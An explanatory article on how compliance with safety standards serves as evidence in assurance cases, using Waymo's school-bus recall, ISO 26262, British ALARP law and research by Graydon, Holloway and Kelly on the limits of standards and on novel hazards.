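# Compliance with safety standards as evidence in an assurance case, and the hazards it can miss

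## Safety standards, assurance cases and novel hazards

A safety standard is a published document that sets requirements or recommendations meant to keep the risk of harm from a product, process or organisation acceptable. Compliance means meeting a standard's requirements. An assurance case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system has a required property in a given use and environment. It is a safety case when its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. People who write safety cases often cite compliance with standards as part of the evidence. However, the people who write a standard have particular hazards in mind, and a system that meets every clause can still be dangerous in a way they did not consider.

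### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other traffic has to wait. During 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove on too early. The school district of Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

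Waymo traced the events from late September onwards to a software change, which it described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars already had features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to get out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

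The sensors in these cars worked and the software ran as written, but the design was wrong for the situation. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has failed. Functional safety, the older concern, is safety from hazards caused by faults and failures of electrical, electronic or software systems.

The recall form has two fields for naming a breached Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS), one of the mandatory US rules for vehicle design and performance, and both are empty. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains that many of these standards assume a human driver, and that most driverless deployments comply with them by keeping the steering wheel and pedals. FMVSS No. 131 covers the stop arm, but only as equipment on the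 bus. State traffic law imposes the duty to stop for it. A car can therefore drive past the children while complying with every federal standard that applies to it, which is what Waymo's cars did as far as the recall record shows.

US law can address hazards that vehicle safety standards miss. NHTSA acknowledges that its standards cover only a "relatively small part" of a vehicle, but the whole vehicle must pose no unreasonable risk to safety. The agency can require a recall for a defect as well as for a breach of a standard.

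Waymo's overall record is good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only the sort of crashes that people usually report to the police. Cars with a low crash rate can still have a serious flaw in one uncommon situation, and Waymo's flaw around school buses has been hard to remove. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November 2026 that NHTSA was examining whether the recall had worked at all, since most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

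### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a source of potential harm, in the wording of *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a document on vehicle security and safety from the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

In the Waymo case, the harm would be an injured child, and the hazard is a car that moves off while children may be crossing. The probability of harm in any one encounter was probably small, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week and hit nobody in this way. The severity is about as high as any on a city street. The absence of collisions lowers the estimate of the risk, but the hazard existed from the day the software was released.

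### Four kinds of standard

Standards differ in what has to comply. The table gives one example of each kind.

| What has to comply | Example | What an assessor checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A design feature | FMVSS No. 111, rear visibility | Whether the car has the mirrors that the standard prescribes |
| Measured performance | FMVSS No. 135, car brakes | Whether the car stops within a set distance in a set test |
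| The development process | ISO 26262, functional safety of road vehicles | Whether the developers analysed the hazards of malfunctions, derived safety requirements from them and verified the result |
| The organisation's management system | ISO 45001, occupational health and safety | Whether the organisation has a working system for finding and controlling risks to its workers |

The boundaries are not sharp, and No. 111 also specifies how much of the road the mirrors must show. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) groups process and management standards together, and gives ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, as an example. Distinguishing them is useful in a safety case because a developer applies ISO 26262 to a particular product, whereas a management system certificate belongs to an organisation and may cover the making of products that no assessor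 has examined.

A brake test provides direct evidence about the car's brakes only, so even excellent results would not have exposed the school-bus problem. Compliance with a process standard is less direct evidence. Such a standard can require developers to search for hazards it does not list, but it cannot guarantee that they will find them.

Process standards also use integrity levels to grade the rigour that a safety function needs, according to the risk. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a target failure rate. A function in continuous use must have a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and less than once in 100 million hours at SIL 4. Road vehicles have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), which run from A to D. Under ISO 26262, developers score each hazardous event for severity (1 to 3),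 for how often the driving situation arises (1 to 4) and for how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard's table is equivalent to adding these scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A high level is a reason to trust that a function will work as specified, but it does not protect against a wrong specification. Waymo's features for making way for buses could have met the strictest grade and still sent the car past the stop arm.

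### Who may claim compliance

The type of document determines what a claim of compliance can mean. BSI's *A standard for standards* (2011) sets out the British document types, three of which matter most for safety cases.

A specification consists of absolute requirements that an assessor must be able to verify objectively, and anyone claiming compliance must meet them all. A code of practice consists of recommendations, normally with the verb "should". An organisation may claim compliance if it follows the recommendations relevant to it, and it may replace any of them with another practice if it can justify the outcome as equivalent or better. A guide contains information and perhaps some looser recommendations, which are too vague to support a reliable claim, so nobody should claim compliance with one. BSI's more recent web page *What are the seven different types of British Standards* makes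 the same distinctions and notes that management system standards follow the style of a specification.

A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a document that BSI or ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, can produce faster than a full standard. Despite its name, a PAS need not be a specification. *Connected automotive ecosystems*, for example, is a PAS but also a code of practice, and BSI warns users in the foreword not to quote it as if it were a specification.

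Whoever claims that a product complies with a standard is entirely responsible for that claim. BSI does not normally allow a standard to require an outside assessor's approval for a claim to be valid, and it refers false claims to local trading standards officers rather than investigating them itself. The American system for vehicles is similar. NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance, a spokesperson explained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and manufacturers certify their own products. A claim of compliance may therefore rest on months of independent testing or on the maker's own opinion, and a reader of a safety case has to find out which.

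### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case consists of a claim, the facts offered as evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A real case links many of these steps. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, writing for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, give the example of an electrical product. The claim that the product is safe depends on the claim that the electrical hazard is under control. That depends on an undamaged power cable, which depends on adequate insulation. A claim that the author does not break down further needs its own evidence, such as a test result. Many steps hold only under assumptions, such as that the user has experience or that the current stays below a certain level, and the case has to record them.

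For the brakes of a driverless taxi, a case can be as short as three lines:

- Claim: the car can stop in time on the streets where it will carry passengers.
- Argument: a car that passes the tests in FMVSS No. 135 can stop within the distances that driving on those streets demands.
- Evidence: a certificate that the car passed those tests.

The certificate is evidence in the assurance case. By itself, it shows only that a car passed some tests, so the argument has to explain why those results support the claim.

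A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. One defeater for this argument would be that the test track was dry, while the streets are icy for two months of the year. A defeater for the evidence would be that the maker has changed the brake pads since the test. The school-bus events are a defeater for the claim itself, because a car with excellent brakes does not stop in time if its software releases them.

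Adler and Kläs recommend an assurance case when there is too little experience of using a technology in safety-critical systems, because its writer can fit the argument to the particular system. The structure of an assurance case does not determine how safe the system must be. Adler and Kläs describe a proposal from ExamAI, a German research project, that uses two independent lines of argument. The first is that the developers have reduced the risk as far as practicable, and the second uses numbers to show that the reduction is sufficient. The first resembles the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test, long familiar in Britain. A risk meets that test when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

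Vehicle regulators have begun to require such cases. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system. At a March session, a co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts relied more on these, and on monitoring vehicles in service, than on pass/fail tests, according to minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer must demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In the United States, by contrast, the Congressional Research Service found in March 2026 that there was no standardised way to evaluate the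 safety of such systems.

### Novel hazards

A novel hazard is one that a system poses but that the standard applied to it does not address, either because the hazard is new or because the standard's authors did not expect it in that kind of system. Novelty is relative to the standard, so a hazard can be novel even if every driver knows about it.

Some hazards are discovered only after a safety standard is written. In 2013, researchers reported that deliberate changes a person can hardly see can make a neural network misclassify an image. ISO 26262 was first published in 2011, so its first edition could not have addressed this effect.

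Other hazards are well known elsewhere but new to this kind of system. Human drivers have long driven into floods. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles, whose software might slow for standing water on faster roads without stopping. Waymo first responded by tightening its bad-weather restrictions, which in effect narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. Illegally passing school buses is another familiar hazard, and human drivers do it often enough that Waymo's safety board looked at their rates before deciding on a recall. But people do it out of impatience or inattention, and the usual countermeasures,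 such as fines and cameras, influence people without correcting software that mispredicts what the bus will do.

A standard can also miss a hazard that is already known, even in systems of the same kind, because the hazard is outside its scope. Hacking is the clearest example. BSI explains that safety and security developed as separate disciplines with separate standards, with safety dealing with unintentional harm and security with malicious acts. A safety case that relies only on a functional safety standard can miss an attack that would be obvious to any security engineer. Functional insufficiencies raise the same problem. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as built, so a developer who complies only with ISO 26262 has left out a type of hazard for which published requirements already exist.

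Whether a hazard is novel depends partly on how specifically the analyst describes it. "A car passes a stopped school bus" has been a hazard for as long as there have been school buses, but "A waiting car moves off because its software predicts that it is in the way" has no counterpart in the accident statistics for human drivers. Analysts need both descriptions, because the broad one leads them to traffic law and crash records, and the narrow one leads them to the mechanism that engineers have to change.

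## Why meeting a standard counts as evidence of safety

Regulators, courts and engineers give weight to compliance with a standard, even though a standard can overlook a hazard. They do so for five common reasons, some much stronger than others. Most of these reasons are stronger for a familiar system than for a new one.

### Reasons for trusting a standard

Committees add requirements to standards after accidents, so a developer who follows a standard avoids mistakes that others have already made. This is a good reason to count compliance as evidence of safety when the new system resembles the old ones, but it weakens as the systems become less alike. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway give the example of a rule against most backward branches, which are jumps to an earlier point in a program. Such a rule might have prevented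 errors in assembly language, the low-level code that programmers once wrote by hand, but it does not apply to software in most modern languages.

Standards also carry the agreement of many experts, who together know more than any single developer. Their agreement is fair evidence that the requirements are sensible, but weak evidence that they are sufficient. It shows only that the members of a committee could all accept the text, and some may work for companies that will have to comply with it. ISO 26262 offers guidance to "help avoid" risk, which, as Graydon and Holloway point out, falls short of any established test of acceptable risk. They add that it may be unfair to expect more from an industry consensus document that has to suit a diverse supply chain. Experts also make mistakes. In slides from 2012, John Knight of the University of Virginia doubted that committees' deliberations are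 free of faults, and cited the separate document that clarifies DO-178B, an earlier edition of the standard for aircraft software. He wanted people to try out a standard under laboratory conditions before anyone publishes it.

An outsider can check compliance, which makes it stronger evidence than a developer's word that a product is safe. But the requirements being checked may not measure safety directly. DO-178C, the current aircraft software standard, requires developers to review the software requirements and to test the code to a specified degree of coverage. None of the standard's requirements directly measures how the software affects the aircraft's safety, or even whether the code is correct. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a "large inductive gap" between assurance of the process and integrity of the software. The gap is smaller in older branches of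 engineering. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts their standards, which define the properties of the product and sometimes the exact method of analysis, with software standards, which are generic and mostly about process. An outside check is therefore strong evidence that the developer met the requirements, but how strongly it supports a claim of safety depends on what those requirements measure.

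Compliance also makes systems comparable. If two cars have passed the same brake test, a regulator can compare their stopping distances. Process standards allow only a rough comparison because they usually let developers meet a requirement in any suitable way, so two compliant products may come from very different methods. One defence standard that Graydon and Holloway mention applies to both soldiers' personal equipment and aircraft carriers.

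Finally, a standard saves work. Without one, every kettle maker would have to argue from scratch that its insulation is thick enough. Once a standard has settled that question, developers can concentrate on whatever is unusual about their product. Compliance is evidence of safety, and not just a convenience, if the people who wrote the standard worked out correctly how much protection is enough. British safety regulators routinely rely on that assumption.

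### Relevant good practice in British safety law

British law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as equivalent to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, presume that an employer will adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

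The law gives no formula for cases between these extremes. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's October 2025 guide for its inspectors, quotes figures that a former head of HSE suggested at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. An employer might have to spend up to three times the value of the benefit where workers are at risk, about twice the value for low risks to the public, and around ten times for higher ones. On those figures, a measure that prevents £1 million worth of harm from a high public risk could be reasonably practicable at a cost of almost £10 million.

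In most cases, inspectors compare the employer's precautions with "relevant good practice" instead of doing this calculation. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when applied appropriately to a relevant case. Documents from BSI, ISO and similar bodies may qualify, but only if HSE recognises them. They carry less weight than HSE's guidance, which ranks below an Approved Code of Practice. A court will find a defendant at fault for departing from the relevant part of an approved code unless the defendant shows that it complied with the law in another way.

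Good practice can replace the calculation because the people who wrote it have, in theory, already done it. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular that HSE has since withdrawn, explained that an employer whose good practice fully meets the ALARP test need not explicitly consider cost, feasibility and remaining risk again, although the legal duty remains. This helps employers in court, where they have to prove that they could not reasonably have done more. An employer may choose a different method from the recognised one, but HSE then expects it to demonstrate that its method controls the risk at least as well.

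Compliance may be insufficient when the hazard is high or the situation complex, especially if the circumstances lie partly outside the scope of the good practice. HSE sets out what an employer must do in such a case:

1. Review the accidents that could happen and the arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating them.
2. Identify the relevant good practice.
3. Comply with it as far as it applies.
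4. Ask whether any other measures would reduce the risk further.
5. Adopt those that are reasonably practicable.

A safety case that rests entirely on compliance stops at the third step. A new technology may have no relevant good practice, and the employer then has to go back to what HSE calls "first principles" and compare the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Professional judgement is often enough for this, but harder cases may need a formal cost-benefit analysis. ONR takes the same position for nuclear sites. It describes relevant good practice as a policy concept with no legal basis of its own, and says it is usually only a starting point when the circumstances are novel or the risk is high.

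Gas companies in Britain have proposed to heat homes with pure hydrogen, and HSE (2026) advised them to apply the existing gas safety framework, including ALARP. New evidence was still needed. HSE reviewed one set for a trial in Fife, Scotland, and a separate, broader set for a possible wider roll-out, since other places would involve situations and uses that the trial did not include. HSE expects AI, another new technology, to become more routine in time. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it wants AI risk to stop being novel as benchmarks develop, and employers to manage it like any other risk.

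Most of HSE's published guidance on this subject is more than twenty years old. HSE (2025) describes its guidelines for inspectors as under review and the earlier versions as historical, so anyone writing a British safety case should check for a replacement. The nuclear guide is recent and keeps the same approach.

### Compliance in court

A claim in negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. Following a recognised standard is evidence of reasonable care, and in English law it will often defeat the claim. The UK Supreme Court considered the limits of that defence in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

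Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire, where noise damaged her hearing. From 1971 to 1989 the noise was between 85 and 90 decibels, measured as exposure over eight hours. A government code of practice from 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels, with a warning that some risk would remain because some people are more susceptible than others. The judges decided by three to two that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when proposals for a lower European limit became generally known. Employers then had two years to act, until 1 January 1990, so Mrs Baker lost her case.

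The court held two large companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, potentially liable from the beginning of 1985, five years before the average employer, because by early 1983 they understood that noise below the limit would harm some of their workers. Compliance is a weaker defence for an organisation that knows the standard is inadequate, so the same reasoning could count against a developer whose own tests reveal a hazard that the applicable standard omits. The two dissenting judges would have gone further, because they thought the material available by 1976, including the code itself, should have alerted every employer to the danger, and that ear protectors would have reduced it at a modest cost.

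Lord Dyson, agreeing with the majority in a UK Supreme Court judgment, wrote that no rule of law makes a code of practice the standard of care. A code might not protect a defendant, for example, if interested parties have weakened it by heavy lobbying, if everybody in the field has come to accept the danger with apathy, or if the code has fallen behind technology or scientific understanding. A writer of safety cases can treat each of these as a possible defeater for an argument from compliance. The third is the most likely to matter for an automated vehicle or an AI system.

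The judgments also record that a government committee on noise advised against quick legislation in 1963. One of its reasons was that minimum standards would imply that compliance was enough, even in workplaces with important hazards at lower noise levels.

Under the US Code, complying with a federal motor vehicle safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the law that judges have developed through their decisions. If one of Waymo's cars had hit a child beside a school bus, the company could not have escaped a claim merely by showing that the car met every federal standard.

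In product liability, unlike in negligence, the claimant has to show that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that it brings software developers and providers of AI systems under this strict form of liability. According to a passage of the directive's preamble quoted by the testing company Nemko, a product should be presumed defective if it fails to comply with product safety requirements. This presumption helps only the claimant, so breaking a safety rule can hurt a manufacturer in court more than following it helps. The presumption of defectiveness is separate from the "presumption of conformity" in EU product law, which lets a manufacturer use certain standards to show that it has met legal requirements.

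### Whether standards work

All of this assumes that standards make systems safer. Graydon and Holloway studied how to test that assumption for software. They organised a workshop alongside the European Dependable Computing Conference in May 2014, and their paper builds on its position papers and discussion. It does not measure the effect of any standard. The "unplanned experiment" in its title is the practice of accepting software because it complies with a standard that nobody has tested. This is an experiment because people learn only afterwards whether the systems are safe, and it is unplanned unless someone collects the right data.

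Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence that such standards are effective overall, and no widely agreed definition of "effective". The workshop produced four candidate definitions. A standard might count as effective if it limits uncertainty about whether a system is safe, if it prevents or catches particular mistakes, if it makes developers more competent or keeps incompetent ones out of the market, or if it gives certifiers the power to demand a better design. A standard could succeed by one definition and fail by another. For example, a vaguely worded standard could still give a good assessor the leverage to block a dangerous product.

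Graydon and Holloway are unconvinced by the common argument that aviation software's excellent safety record supports the use of standards. Careful developers may be the reason the software both complies and operates safely, and several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between compliance and safety either. Serious failures are rare, assessors differ in how strict they are, and several editions of a standard may have been in use. Even if standards did make older aircraft safer, the effect might not carry over to systems with more complex software or more autonomy.

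Better tests are possible, though each has a drawback. Researchers could compare the defects in software built to different standards, if companies were willing to release the data. John McDermid, a participant, proposed examining whether standards work better at higher integrity levels, which would test the main claim behind SIL and ASIL grades. Researchers could also run experiments on single techniques, such as planting defects in a program and counting those that reviewers find. These experiments can establish cause and effect, but a technique may work differently in combination with others, and the reviewers may be students, who are easier to recruit than professionals. A survey could expose a problem with a standard by showing that assessors interpret the same requirement differently, but agreement among them would not prove that the standard works.

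All these tests would miss some important decisions because the standard doesn't cover them. ISO 26262 governs how a manufacturer designs an electronic stability control system, if it fits one. Graydon and Holloway observe that the decision whether to fit one might affect safety more.

In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid compared what assurance cases and prescriptive guidelines each contribute to confidence in the same system. They described how a developer could apply each approach to the software of an aircraft's wheel braking system. They concluded that the approaches complement each other, and that an explicit argument has a crucial role even under a prescriptive standard. All four researchers develop assurance-case methods. Their worked example shows what each approach reveals about a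 system, but it cannot show which would lead to fewer accidents.

Neither study gives a figure for how much compliance reduces the risk of harm. This research therefore does not support treating an integrity level in a safety case as if it were a measured failure rate.

### The case for fixed requirements

The best defence of standards is a comparison with the alternative, letting each developer write its own argument. That is expensive, because experts have to write an argument for each system and other experts have to judge it. The quality of both the writing and the judging may vary. At the 2014 workshop, Holloway and a colleague proposed investigating whether safety assessors have the skills and education to evaluate the arguments that some standards require.

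A developer who writes its own safety argument chooses which claims to make and which evidence to show, and it may have spent years on a product it is eager to sell. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. A standard's fixed list of requirements leaves the developer less room to select favourable evidence. If the standard requires a brake test, a missing result is obvious, and a car that exceeds the maximum stopping distance fails, however persuasive the developer's argument is. The assessor can refuse a certificate without having to out-argue developers who know the system better.

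This defence is strongest for measurable requirements and familiar hazards. Process standards leave more room for negotiation, and DO-178C allows alternative methods if the certifiers agree. A developer under commercial pressure has little reason to look for hazards that the standard omits. But the lack of proof that standards work is a poor reason to prefer a bespoke argument, unless someone can show that bespoke arguments work better.

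Regulators can ask for both a safety case and compliance with standards. British nuclear operators must produce safety cases under licence conditions that set high-level goals and let the operator choose how to meet them. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* quotes the regulator's assessment principles, which also call for compliance with appropriate standards where the reliability of a safety system depends significantly on software. The operator therefore has to take the ordinary precautions and also explain why the plant is safe.

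## How to state a compliance claim and test what it supports

A safety case that cites a standard can easily leave out the argument that connects compliance with safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "guideline-based" type of argument, in which a developer shows that a system follows an established framework and infers that its risk is acceptable. In the slides *5 criteria for credibility*, Jackson (2013) used the term "delegation" for arguments from process, such as "S was built using IEC61508". Jackson thought these arguments were acceptable for consumers but not for producers. A passenger has little choice but to trust the standard, whereas the company that built the vehicle can show how it controlled each hazard.

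Developers can make the same omission even when they cite no standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises an AI safety case that gives evidence for its claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument connecting the two.

### Five premises

Inferring "is safe" from "complies" requires five premises. The defeaters in the table come from an invented example in which the maker of a driverless shuttle bus for a hospital site applied ISO 26262 to the braking system.

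| Premise | Reviewer's question | Typical defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The system meets each applicable clause. | Where is the result for each clause, and who agreed that the others do not apply? | The developers marked a clause as inapplicable without giving a reason. |
| 2. The evidence is true and concerns this version. | Which version did the developers test, and what have they changed since? | The test report is for release 4.1, but the shuttle runs release 4.2. |
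| 3. The standard applies to this system and use. | Do the standard's scope and assumptions fit the way people will use the system? | The hazard analysis relies on a driver to brake if the system fails, and the shuttle has no driver. |
| 4. The standard's requirements, if met, control the hazards it addresses. | What evidence is there that these measures work, and how well? | Reviewers who follow the required procedure miss most timing errors. |
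| 5. The standard addresses every hazard that matters here. | Which hazards of this system have no clause? | The shuttle takes a drifting plastic bag for a child and brakes so hard that standing passengers fall, although nothing has failed. |

If one premise is false, the shuttle may still be safe, but its compliance no longer shows that it is. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, distinguish undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe it is false. The out-of-date test report undercuts the claim that the shuttle is safe, while a series of broken hips among its passengers would rebut it.

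The templates also give a general form for arguing from compliance to safety. A writer may replace the claim that a system has a property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements, if the writer also shows, in a side claim, that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. A safety case that cites a standard without this side claim omits the part of the argument most open to dispute.

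Deciding whether a standard applies takes some judgement. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, found no agreed list of standards for developing an automated vehicle. New documents appear frequently and some compete, so the safety case has to justify the choice of standards. One standard may also depend on others. For example, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), complying with any single standard for the EU's AI Act is insufficient.

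A component's certificate can depend on assumptions that its buyer has to check. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers. The camera works only if it can detect the workers' body heat through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear.

The premise that the requirements work is especially hard to support for software. Adler and Klaes point out that the numerical targets for integrity levels apply only to random hardware faults. Functional safety standards treat all software faults as systematic and do not define how effective the measures against them should be. A braking controller can therefore meet its hardware target and still contain a programming error whose probability nobody has estimated. The problem is more obvious with machine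 learning. A SIL 4 function that acts on demand should fail less than once in 10,000 demands, but in 2022 Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand.

In Graydon and Holloway's view, compliance with a standard can never guarantee safety. They explain that a standard could address every condition that engineers know to be necessary and still fail, because a requirement is too weak or because nobody has yet discovered another necessary condition. Good version control is one of the known conditions, and a good standard should require it because poor control of software versions would undermine test results.

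Some standards leave the identification of hazards to another document. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, assumes that engineers have already derived the software's requirements from a safety analysis of the larger system, and excludes all safety analyses from its scope. If that analysis missed a hazard, the software can comply fully and still be dangerous.

### What an audit tests

An audit normally tests only whether the system meets the standard's clauses and whether the evidence is true and current. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association ZVEI, describes the audit as one of three checks under ISO 26262. Reviewers, typically other project members, examine individual work products, which are the documents and other results that the standard requires. Auditors check that the company carries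 out the safety plan and the standard's processes. A safety assessor then judges whether the product has achieved functional safety, usually relying on the review and audit results.

The assessor goes further than the auditor. According to ZVEI, a fulfilled requirement only indicates that the developers have achieved the objective behind it, and the assessor also considers the state of the art and engineering knowledge of the field. A good assessor may therefore reject a measure that fits the wording of a clause but does not work. But the main criteria are still the objectives of ISO 26262, and the assessor is still judging functional safety. That judgement does not cover the passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes for a plastic bag, because the braking system has not malfunctioned. ZVEI treats full compliance as a minimum for functional safety and generally insufficient for product safety.

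More thorough auditing would not solve this, because auditors work from the standard's clauses and have nothing to check for a hazard that no clause covers. Adler and Klaes observe that an auditor can check every work product while the argument from those products to safety remains implicit. Leaving it implicit does little harm as long as the standard's basic assumptions hold, such as that safety functions are fairly simple and do not adapt much to the situation. That assumption holds for an emergency stop, but not for a shuttle that has to decide whether to swerve around a cyclist.

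Citing compliance can also make the argument circular. Compliance with ISO 26262 depends, among other things, on an accepted safety case for functional safety. If the safety case for the whole vehicle cites that compliance as evidence, its reviewer should check that the two safety cases do not simply rely on each other.

### Compliance arguments and safety arguments

A reader can learn from a certificate that a product meets each requirement, but not how. In 2012, five researchers from the University of York and the University of Virginia proposed that developers write out the reasoning in a compliance argument (they used the word "conformance").

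The researchers thought this necessary because developers have to interpret a standard before they can comply with it. Some requirements are broad goals, and others deliberately leave the method open. A developer can also satisfy the wording of a requirement but miss its purpose. IEC 61508, for example, requires readable source code and a review of every module. If the reviewers look only for errors, they may review every module and still leave the code unreadable. An outside assessor might notice, but the researchers mention anecdotes of developers seeking out lenient assessors.

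A compliance argument starts with the claim that the product meets the standard and divides it into a claim for each requirement. In the researchers' example, the requirement is an objective in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, that source code should be accurate and consistent. They listed conditions that would violate the objective, such as arithmetic overflow and variables without an initial value, and claimed that the code was free of each. One claim was that calculations with fractional numbers would never cause a runtime error. A narrower claim under it was that rounding would never lead the program to divide by zero, with an analysis report and test cases as evidence. Auditors from American and European certification authorities saw the complete argument and found that it helped them understand the evidence.

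A safety argument starts from the claim that the product is safe, and typically divides that claim by hazard. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013) gives the example of a robot that delivers parts in a factory. One hazard is that it could hit a worker. The argument, which needs no standard, combines the claim that the robot stops short of any worker in its path with supporting test results and the stated assumption that workers move no faster than 20 miles per hour.

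If a developer forgets a required test, a reader of the compliance argument will see a requirement with no evidence beneath it. But the argument still looks complete when the standard itself omits a hazard. A safety argument has a separate branch for that hazard if somebody has identified it. A compliance argument concludes only that the product meets the standard, so it can be flawless even if the standard does nothing for safety.

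The two arguments can share material. If a standard requires a fault-tolerant design, the safety argument can cite the part of the compliance argument that shows the product has one. Loba and colleagues propose a similar structure for automated vehicles. Compliance with standards supports the claim that the company's development process is adequate. A separate argument about the product has to show that the vehicle stays within set limits on risk, both overall and in particular scenarios, which even perfect compliance would not fully establish.

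### Testing the standard's own reasoning

Every safety standard contains an argument, usually unwritten, that its requirements lead to safety. Graydon and Kelly devised a method for testing this argument. The analyst first writes down the claim that users want compliance to support, even if it doesn't appear in the standard. Below that claim, the analyst lists the objectives of each group of requirements, then the requirements themselves and the evidence needed to meet them. The analyst copies the standard's wording as closely as possible, so that any gap in the standard also appears in the written argument.

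The analyst then criticises the argument, looking for vague terms, hidden assumptions, known fallacies, and lines of reasoning that seem independent but rely on the same support. Bad experience with similar systems counts against the argument, as does the absence of a useful practice that the standard could have required. To decide how much evidence a standard should require, the analyst applies the principle "as confident as reasonably practicable", which Brian Randell first proposed. Under this principle, the standard should require a useful form of evidence unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk and the confidence it would add. Finally, the analyst rereads the standard to check that each problem is in the standard itself and not in the reconstruction.

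Graydon and Kelly tried the method on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and found 121 issues. Some were vague wording, and others were places where the standard didn't require evidence that would have substantially increased confidence in a product's security. Committees had already reviewed and revised the standard several times, which suggests that ordinary review misses many such issues. The count doesn't measure how insecure the certified products are. Graydon and Kelly didn't include the companion document that tells evaluators how to apply the standard, and it may clear up some of the vagueness.

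Few writers of safety cases will have time to analyse a whole standard in this way, but they can analyse the clauses their case relies on most.

### Wording the claim

A developer can claim compliance with ISO 26262 without meeting every requirement. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the management part of the first edition, allows two exceptions. The developer may tailor the safety activities to the project in advance and show that a requirement does not apply. The developer may also leave an applicable requirement unmet, given a rationale that passes an assessment. Two products can therefore comply with the same standard although one meets fewer of its requirements, so readers need to know which requirements the developer left out.

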